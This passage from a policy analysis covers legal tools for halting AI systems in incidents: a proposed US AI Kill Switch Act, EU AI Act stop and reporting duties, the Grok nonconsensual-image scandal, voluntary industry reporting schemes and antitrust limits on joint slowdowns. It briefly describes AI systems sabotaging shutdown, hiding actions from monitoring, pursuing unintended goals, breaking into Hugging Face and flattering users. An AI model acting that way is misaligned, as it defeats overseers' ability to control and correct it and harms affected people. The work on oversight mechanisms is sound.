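Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. The Secretary would have to weigh the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

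A "covered incident" would trigger the emergency power. One occurs when a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or through unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Homeland Security Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action. The company would have to carry out the order itself, preserve the weights and telemetry (the system's operating records), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by audit or inspection. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million.

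A company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as refusal. On that timetable, Anthropic would have had an answer by 19 June, eleven days before the government lifted its controls. Within 60 days of the order, a company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill lets only the company under the order petition, so a reseller or a hospital that depended on the model could not.

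The bill probably would not have authorised the June order. Amazon's researchers had found a way past the safeguards, but nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model pursuing goals of its own, and the bill excludes what happens in structured testing. The bill also leaves export law unchanged, so a government that wanted to act quickly could still send a letter like Lutnick's and avoid the bill's conditions.

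Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to meet the official minimum and then stop competing on safety. His first point is a stronger objection to the emergency power than to the duty to build shutdown controls, because a company could use those controls on its own initiative within minutes. A supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office stresses that duty, arguing that no law now guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems.

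By late November 2026, Congress had not acted on the bill, which was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk lists cosponsors from both parties. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise, someone would have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress. Democrats will control that Congress, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. He prefers self-policing, as in the voluntary White House Accord he signed with AI companies in September.

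### The bill applied to several owners

Suppose the fault in the Rotterdam wholesaler's agent had come from an update that the German software firm sent to all its customers. Suppose also that thousands of agents had begun paying invoices twice, and that by Saturday losses had passed $100 million. Homeland Security could plausibly decide that this was a covered incident and write to the Californian laboratory. A gateway here means a service that passes an agent's requests to whichever of several models is available.

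| Party | Likely position under the bill | What the order to the laboratory would leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Covered | Instructions it has already sent to the agents |
| German software firm | Not covered unless it earns $500 million from the technology | The faulty program |
| Gateway | Subject to the same revenue test | Requests passed on to another company's model |
| Cloud company | Not covered for renting out servers, but perhaps covered if it also resells the model | The servers on which the program runs |
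| Wholesaler | Not covered, since it does not offer the technology to others | The agent's passwords and accounts |
| Bank | Not covered | Payments waiting in the queue |

Even if the laboratory complied fully, the program could switch to a rival's model and keep making payments. Homeland Security could then send an order to the rival, if that company was large enough for the bill to cover, but the program could switch again. The software firm and the bank are best placed to act, but the bill gives the department no emergency power over either.

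Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a more precise tool, Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a single agent or a whole company's account and block the credentials an agent needs. The bill would not require the German firm or the wholesaler to have such a tool.

The Secretary could narrow this gap through the annual rulemaking, which can redefine who is covered. A lower revenue threshold might bring in the software firm. But each company would still receive its own order, to carry out "as soon as practicable", and no provision determines who acts first. The duty to preserve evidence covers the laboratory's weights and telemetry, but the log that would show which invoices the agents paid twice belongs to the German firm or its customers.

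The laboratory would have to tell Dutch and German users about the order, as far as practicable, but neither it nor the department would have to tell those countries' authorities. The bill lets the department investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law" but does not mention cooperation with foreign regulators. It also sets no conditions for lifting an order, whereas in June the government and Anthropic at least negotiated a staged return. In this case, the laboratory could persuade the Secretary that its model was sound, and the model would return to service even though the program using it still paid every invoice twice.

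Even the Hugging Face intrusion might fall outside the bill. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. However, the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached the internet. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had named alongside the unreleased model. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the phrase covers the whole episode.

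The reporting deadline would have been too late anyway. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. Even if OpenAI's discovery on 5 July had counted, its report would not have been due until 20 July, a week after the agents' last action at Hugging Face.

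## European law: the AI Act and the Grok investigations

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, orders would go to one company at a time. The EU AI Act gives separate duties to the organisation that uses a dangerous system, the company that supplied it, national regulators and the European Commission. Lawmakers amended the EU Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text.

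The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in certain regulated products and in listed fields such as hiring, policing and water supply. Most of these duties would not apply to the Rotterdam wholesaler's agent, because ordering frozen fish is not a listed use. Suppose instead that the German software firm sells a Dutch water company an agent to keep the chlorine in drinking water at a safe level. This agent also depends on the Californian laboratory's model, and one night the agent starts adding far too much chlorine.

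### The chain of duties for a high-risk system

The water company's staff should be able to stop the agent themselves. Article 14 requires the German firm to let the people overseeing the system interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, but stopping the dosing is not enough here, because untreated water may carry disease. Someone has to take over the dosing by hand. Perez points out that no public authority has any power over the button.

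As the deployer, the water company also has duties under Article 26(5). It must monitor the agent and suspend its use if the company has reason to think that using the agent according to its instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the national regulator for AI systems. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The reference to instructions leaves an odd gap, because a company that had ignored them could argue that it had no duty to suspend use. Perez also objects that the deployer itself judges whether the danger is great enough to require suspension.

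A suspension covers only the water company's own use. If a Belgian waterworks runs the same agent, the German firm, as the provider, must act under Article 20. A provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its distributors, deployers and importers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also inform the authorities and investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the risk.

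Article 20 requires correction only when a system breaches the Act, so a dangerous system that meets every requirement triggers only the duty to investigate and inform. This gap is probably small for the chlorine agent, which would have difficulty meeting the Act's accuracy and robustness requirements. A bigger problem is that notices go down the supply chain, and Article 20 does not require the German firm to tell the laboratory or the cloud company anything. If an update to the model caused the overdose, the laboratory could be the only company that knows who else uses the same version, and it might learn of the incident from the news.

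Article 73 requires the German firm to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the firm has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits run from the moment the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Event | Latest date for the report |
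|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several member states | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

If the chlorine makes hundreds of people seriously ill but nobody dies and the water keeps flowing, the firm probably has 15 days to report. The word "irreversible" also narrows the two-day rule, because engineers can repair most failures of a water network. The firm may send an incomplete report first and the rest later, which makes the short limits easier to meet.

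The authority has seven days from the report to take measures, and it must tell the Commission immediately. Meanwhile, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. This rule protects evidence, but it is hard to follow when a system needs an emergency repair in the middle of the night. A prudent firm would keep a copy of the faulty version and call the authority before installing the new one.

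Perez counts four actors with the power to halt an AI system under the Act, three of them private: the human overseer, the deployer and the provider. The only link the Act creates between them is a duty to notify one another in a set order. It does not specify the order in which they must act or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

### National measures, objections and the Commission

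Suppose the German firm insists that its agent works properly. Under Article 79, the Dutch authority evaluates the agent. If it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the agent within at most 15 working days. The firm must then correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. A Dutch finding can therefore protect people in Belgium before any Belgian authority has acted.

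If the firm does not comply, the Dutch authority must itself restrict, withdraw or recall the agent on the Dutch market and notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take suitable restrictive measures of their own, so the Dutch authority does not have to persuade 26 governments one by one.

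If Germany objected, the Commission would step in under Article 81. It would consult the Dutch authority and the firm, and decide within six months of the original notification. If it found the Dutch measure justified, every member state would have to restrict the agent; otherwise the Dutch would have to lift their measure. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the deadlines are shorter, at 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision. The Dutch measure stays in force during the dispute, so the country where people are getting ill can protect them at once. But the Belgian waterworks could keep using the agent for months unless the Belgian authority opened its own evaluation.

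Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The national authority can order the operator to remove the danger, and the Commission reviews the order. But as Perez notes, the Commission can only declare the order justified and propose other measures. The other member states have no automatic duty to follow.

The 2026 amendments moved enforcement for some systems from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office has sole responsibility for enforcing the Act against a system whose provider also developed the underlying model, or one that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, many financial uses and law enforcement. The AI Office would normally be responsible for ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI developed both the model and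 the product. The Dutch authority remains responsible for the chlorine agent, because two companies share the work and the agent controls critical infrastructure.

This gives the simplest supply chains a single regulator and leaves those split between companies to national authorities. If the Dutch authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office has up to 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant.

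The Commission, not the Dutch authority, has the power under the Act to order the laboratory to change or withdraw its model. Under Article 93, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Among the forty instruments Perez surveyed, this is the only binding stop provision that applies to the general-purpose model underneath an AI system.

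Article 93 is poorly suited to emergencies, though. It sets no deadline for compliance, and the Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue". Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. By contrast, the US government's letter of June 2026 took Fable 5 offline the same evening, without a hearing. A provider that resisted the Commission could probably keep its model available for months, but would risk a large fine afterwards.

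### Which duties already apply

Most of the duties in the chlorine example do not yet bind anyone. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments postponing the high-risk rules entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, the federation of Europe's leasing industry.

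| Provision | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deployer's suspension, provider's correction, written agreements with suppliers (Arts. 26(5), 20, 25(4)) | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Serious-incident reports for high-risk systems (Art. 73) | Outside the postponed chapter, but probably without effect until the high-risk classification applies |
| National measures and objections (Arts. 79 and 81) | Usable against prohibited practices and breaches of transparency rules already in application |
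| Measures against compliant but dangerous high-risk systems (Art. 82) | Applicable since August 2026 on Perez's reading, with the same practical limit as Art. 73 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models (Arts. 93 and 101) | Applicable since August 2026 |

The postponement also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market before its new compliance date stays outside these rules unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Software firms update agents so often that many agents will probably lose this exemption, but the Act leaves room for argument about which changes are significant. Replacing the underlying model with another company's might well count, whereas moving to a new version of the same model might not.

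The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could have relied on this exclusion for the unreleased model in the Hugging Face intrusion, as it could have on the testing exception in the AI Kill Switch Act. The rule on real-world testing might not have helped a regulator, since it seems to be meant for tests that a company plans.

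### What suppliers must agree in writing

Article 25(4) of the AI Act comes closest to requiring the companies behind an agent to prepare for incidents together. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

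For the chlorine agent, the German firm would need an agreement with the laboratory and probably one with the cloud company. Because the provider must disable or recall a dangerous system and investigate serious incidents, there is a good argument that the agreements must cover the help it needs to do so. But Article 25(4) does not mention stopping a system. It does not require the laboratory to answer the phone at night, cut off one customer's agents without cutting off the others', keep its logs, or wait for the German firm's consent before restoring service. Two companies could sign an agreement that covers only documentation and test results and believe in good faith that they had done enough.

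Each agreement also binds only two companies. The laboratory and the cloud company each have obligations to the German firm but none to each other, and the water company is not a party to either agreement. If the German firm's only engineer on duty is asleep, the water company has no right under Article 25(4) to call the laboratory directly. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, and a clause on emergency stops would be an obvious addition.

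Perez finds a similar gap in Article 25(2), which applies when another company becomes a system's provider. This happens when the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose. The original provider must then cooperate closely and supply information and reasonable technical access, but the Act directs this cooperation mainly at conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements.

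Suppose the German firm had sold a general office agent, and the water company had decided on its own to let it control the chlorine. The water company would become the provider and have the duty to correct or disable the system, though the German firm would still run the program. If the German firm had clearly stated that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system, Article 25(2) would not require it to cooperate. The water company would then have a legal duty to stop the agent but might be able to do little more than disconnect its own pumps.

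### Incidents caused by several systems together

Article 73 refers to a link between "the AI system" and the incident, in the singular. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft guidance on the article has the same limitation. They read it as covering only one system failing on one occasion, which leaves out harm that builds up from many small events or from systems reacting to one another. They cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which pushed up prices by responding to each other without any agreement between the sellers. In the 2010 "Flash Crash", automated trading systems wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes.

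The Act's wording is broader than this criticism of the guidance suggests. Its definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly, and providers must report an incident even if the link to their system is only likely. Once a system is on the market, Article 72 requires its provider to analyse, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe the guidance as legally binding from August 2026, but Article 73 presents it only as help with compliance, so it cannot remove indirect harm from the Act's definition. A provider that knew its system had contributed to a serious incident could not safely leave it unreported on the grounds that another company's system had also contributed.

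But separate reports may not explain an incident that two systems cause together. Suppose a power company's agent cuts the electricity to the pumps at peak hours, and the chlorine agent responds to the slower flow by raising the dose. Both agents work as their makers intended, but the combined result makes people ill. Even if both systems were high-risk and both providers reported within 15 days, each report would cover only half of the sequence, and the Act makes no one responsible for noticing that the two are related. Neither provider would have to give its logs to the other or wait before restarting. The authorities could compare the reports and, if the danger extended to two or more member states, propose a joint investigation with support from the AI Office.

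In the petrol-station example, Article 73 would not require a report no matter how the Commission worded its guidance, because fuel pricing is not on the high-risk list. Competition authorities are better placed to deal with such cases.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers had Claude carry out a series of innocuous-looking tasks without telling it their purpose. They argue that the draft would not clearly make the attack reportable, because the harm came from the tasks in combination. Article 55 may be more relevant here than Article 73, since it separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

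The Act only partly addresses their complaint that the draft gives outsiders no structured way to report problems. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about an infringement. But a researcher who notices two agents making each other's behaviour worse may not know of any infringement, and would have to guess which company to accuse.

### Grok and the parallel investigations

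In December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered that it could "undress" real people in photographs they uploaded. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Grok generated thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown, who included minors. Much of this took place on X, a social network under the same ownership. One group of companies controlled the model, the program and the platform, so it could have ended the practice everywhere, while governments had to coordinate with each other to respond.

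They didn't. Authorities on four continents opened separate proceedings, most of them in January 2026:

| Authority | Legal route | Measure | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | National rules on online content | Banned Grok | Grok unavailable in both countries |
| United Kingdom: Ofcom, the communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation | None by itself |
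| European Commission | Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms | Ordered X to preserve internal documents | Secured evidence |
| France | Existing criminal inquiry | Widened the inquiry and raided X's Paris offices in February | Gathered evidence |
| India | National rules for online platforms | Demanded compliance reports | Required an answer from the company |
| Brazil: chief prosecutor | Threat of legal action | Gave X five days to stop the images | Set a deadline |
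| California: attorney general | State law | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | Put xAI on notice |

Politicians without regulatory powers also responded. Fifty-seven members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" tools under the AI Act, and US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

xAI responded by blocking such images in places where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks, after X had promised further safeguards. Just Security sees the company's response as proof that it would do the minimum in each country, because no common international standard required more.

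The AI Act played almost no part in the first weeks because it did not explicitly ban such tools. The July amendments added prohibitions on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives their starting date as 2 December 2026, about a year after the scandal began. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the prohibitions cover systems intended to produce such material and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it because their provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The second category could include a general chatbot like Grok.

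The new rules would also change who responds within the EU. Grok and its underlying model come from the same provider, and Grok is part of a very large platform, so the AI Office alone would enforce the ban. A national authority that suspected a breach could ask the AI Office to act and would be entitled to an answer within four months, whereas the first bans on Grok came within weeks. The AI Office could act sooner and on its own initiative, and a single decision could cover all 27 member states. If it delayed, national authorities could not act first under the AI Act and would have to use another law.

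### The lead authority for data protection

The EU already had a system for choosing a lead regulator in data protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that handles personal data in several member states deals mainly with the authority of the state where it has its main EU establishment. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, issues a binding decision. The arrangement resembles the main and secondary proceedings of cross-border insolvency law. In an emergency, any authority concerned may take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months.

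A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is a fake nude made from it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead data-protection authority for X because X's European company is in Dublin. The commission opened an inquiry into the Grok images in February 2026, more than a month after the bans in Indonesia and Malaysia. Just Security's list of early responses includes none from a data-protection authority.

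The rule settled who was in charge but did little to stop the images quickly. The rule itself probably did not cause the delay. In August 2024 the same Irish authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice throughout the EU. A lead authority can evidently act fast if it is willing to use its emergency powers, but an ordinary inquiry may take years, and the other authorities can take only temporary measures in the meantime.

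The lead-authority rule also did not bind French prosecutors, who were investigating crimes, or the Commission, which was enforcing the law on platforms. It had no force outside the EU, including in London, Jakarta and Sacramento. Even within the EU, the same facts resulted in several proceedings led by different authorities, because each law has its own way of choosing who leads.

### Whether the global response failed

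Just Security calls the episode a failure of infrastructure rather than political will. Major jurisdictions responded within days, but none could act decisively for the others, and Grok kept producing sexualised images for users in some places. A ban in Indonesia does little to protect an Indonesian woman whose photograph someone uploads in a country without a ban. The article says this should have been an easy case, because no country protects child sexual abuse material as free expression.

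That is true of the images of children, but the law on fake nudes of adults varies much more, and xAI could cite those differences when it decided where to block them. A better channel between regulators would not have made the adult images illegal where they were lawful.

Independent action also had advantages. Indonesia and Malaysia did not need anyone's agreement to ban Grok, and X offered safeguards to get back in. A single lead authority might have waited for better evidence while the images spread. The company also could not as easily end several investigations under different laws with one settlement or one successful appeal. Just Security gives no figures for the number of images after each measure, so it is difficult to say how much any of this reduced the harm. "Failed" is accurate if the goal was to stop the images everywhere, but too strong if the goal was for national authorities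 to change what the company did on their territory.

A proposal in Just Security would create a rapid response network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, and require members to exchange data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. This would have helped Hugging Face in July 2026 more than it would have helped the people in the Grok images, because Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in. In the Grok case, the problem and the company responsible were widely known within days.

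Its other proposal fits the Grok case better. States would sign agreements obliging each to respond to a notified incident as far as its own law allows, with a minimum response that every signatory could manage. That minimum might be an immediate demand that the company disable the feature for local users while the authorities investigate. Regulators in most of the countries that acted could probably have made such a demand in January. The United States would be the hardest country to include because of its free-speech protections, but xAI is based there and would find US orders the hardest to ignore.

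## Agreements among AI companies and the limits set by antitrust law

AI companies can agree on how to handle an incident without waiting for governments. Four voluntary arrangements now exist or are in draft, three of them drawn up since the Hugging Face intrusion. They mostly cover what a company should report and how it should control its own systems. Promises to act together are rarer. One reason may be antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on. Subscribers have already sued four of the largest AI companies under it.

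### Four voluntary arrangements

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about the most serious risks of their models. The companies that took part at first were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about weaknesses in models (such as a new jailbreak), threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities (such as help with biological weapons). The recipient may use the information only for listed safety purposes. One is incident response, but the Forum describes this as improving response plans in advance and mentions no duty to help another member during an incident.

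Unlike formal reporting, this exchange is continuous, runs in both directions and needs no triggering event. The Forum's brief of May 2026 therefore recommends it for near misses that do not warrant a report. The message board that OpenAI's on-call staff traced on 27 June would have been a good candidate, because other laboratories could have checked their own tests for the same behaviour.

The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements in safety, but does not name any. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in 2025 that details of how companies used the agreement were unclear. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not a member, systematically shared incident data with others in the industry.

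The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, is drafting a broader scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the scheme would be open to AI developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, while government agencies could only observe. Members would report an incident if an AI system entered someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the probing was unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. Operators would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

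A SAFE member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. The member would publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate and describe its repairs within 90. It would also have to keep the agent's prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the program around the model to an aircraft's flight recorder, and says the scheme follows NASA's reporting system for aviation safety.

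If this timetable had applied in July, and OpenAI's discovery on Sunday 5 July had counted as a near miss, OpenAI's report would have been due on Thursday 9 July. The agents began their intrusion at Hugging Face that same day, so the report would have been unlikely to prevent it. But if Hugging Face had also been a member, SAFE could have compared the two companies' reports, which nobody could do that month.

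The US government's guidance comes closest to addressing how to stop an agent. On 16 October 2026, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Their central term is "control incident", which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the definition excludes them. The Rotterdam agent's fish orders might count as a control incident, because the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example.

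According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should have shutdown policies, preserve the model's weights and environment as far as an investigation needs them, and check that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk before work resumes. This answers who decides on a restart, but only within one company. The agencies also ask operators to report control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. A Russian summary, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), adds that operators should notify all affected parties.

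In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga criticises the guidance for being mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. Four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and the executive points out that none of these victims was training or evaluating an agent when it was hit. Mitiga has an interest in selling security to such victims, but the objection is sound. A company in Hugging Face's position may receive a notice, but the guidance is not meant to explain how it can get someone else's agent stopped.

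The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has less to do with incidents involving more than one company. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and NDTV Profit report that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might usefully discover before an incident that a company has no working shutdown procedure, but would not coordinate a shutdown between companies.

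| Arrangement | What sets it off | Who receives information | What a participant does in a live incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Nothing in particular, since sharing is continuous | Other members | May share a warning |
| SAFE (draft) | Unauthorised access and similar events, some near misses | SAFE and affected organisations, later the public | Notifies, reports and keeps evidence |
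| Ten federal practices | A control incident or near miss | Affected parties, NIST and the NSA, the public where appropriate | Stops its own agents |
| White House Accord | Nothing in particular, since controls are continuous | The auditor and the board committee | Follows its own internal controls |

Only the federal practices cover stopping a system, and each operator does that alone. None of the four creates a group to contain an incident jointly, like the coalition that tried to contain the Conficker worm.

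Some companies have prepared well for stopping their own models. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. OpenAI said it had used a similar mechanism to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. To coordinate a response with another company, however, an incident commander still needs a counterpart there.

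Supply contracts could require companies to name those people. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May 2026 found that contracts need stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. NIST plans further guidance on agents and information sharing, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

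### Why a joint slowdown can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. For example, if all the bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, customers pay more for it. US antitrust law is based on the assumption that customers do better when each business decides for itself how much to produce. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement among AI laboratories to slow down could count as an agreement to restrict output, like the bakeries', or as an agreement to slow innovation. Section 1 does not apply to a laboratory that slows down on its own, because it has made no agreement with another company.

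A safety motive may not be enough to make an agreement between competitors lawful. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI laboratories could reply that a short pause after a containment failure limits one dangerous activity and leaves them competing on everything else. But if they argue that competition makes AI dangerous, so they must agree to compete less, their argument is close to the one the Court rejected.

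Companies also lack official guidance on which kinds of cooperation antitrust law allows. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. The commentary adds that AI laboratories cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete. A company that helps choose the test a model must pass may influence whether and when a rival's model reaches the market.

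### The lawsuit over "pacing the frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies and industry-wide cooperation on slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now called SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

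Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that a subscription is worth less if rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them. The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to a statement of July 2026, in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally and asked the government to support a global effort. They accept that each company may slow down on its own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

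There is little public evidence of an agreement. Three executives endorsed a rival's essay, and Altman promised to bring in independent evaluators too, but press accounts of their replies mention no release date or limit on training. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made a joint commitment, beyond holding the same opinion.

Private talks could matter more than the public posts. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* cites a report that the three companies were also working on an industry standards body. Neither activity is unlawful in itself, but the plaintiffs will certainly want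 records of the talks. They will also have to show that subscribers were harmed, which is difficult while the companies keep releasing better models.

The court has so far dealt with a preliminary dispute. SpaceXAI wanted to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company's part of the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not decide whether the alleged agreement existed or broke the law.

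On 12 November four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, made the opposite demand, asking a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* says the groups rely on the state's unfair competition law. If they won, all five companies would have to stop at once without any agreement among them, so the subscribers' argument would do little to challenge the halt.

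### Amodei's request for a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate between laboratories, or at least to permit their talks through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) also quotes Altman's reply that the companies do not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before they begin. Lehane said OpenAI did not need a waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

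Current and former antitrust officials agree that safety cooperation can already be lawful. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward considers existing law sufficient and has offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. Former division head Jonathan Kanter said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

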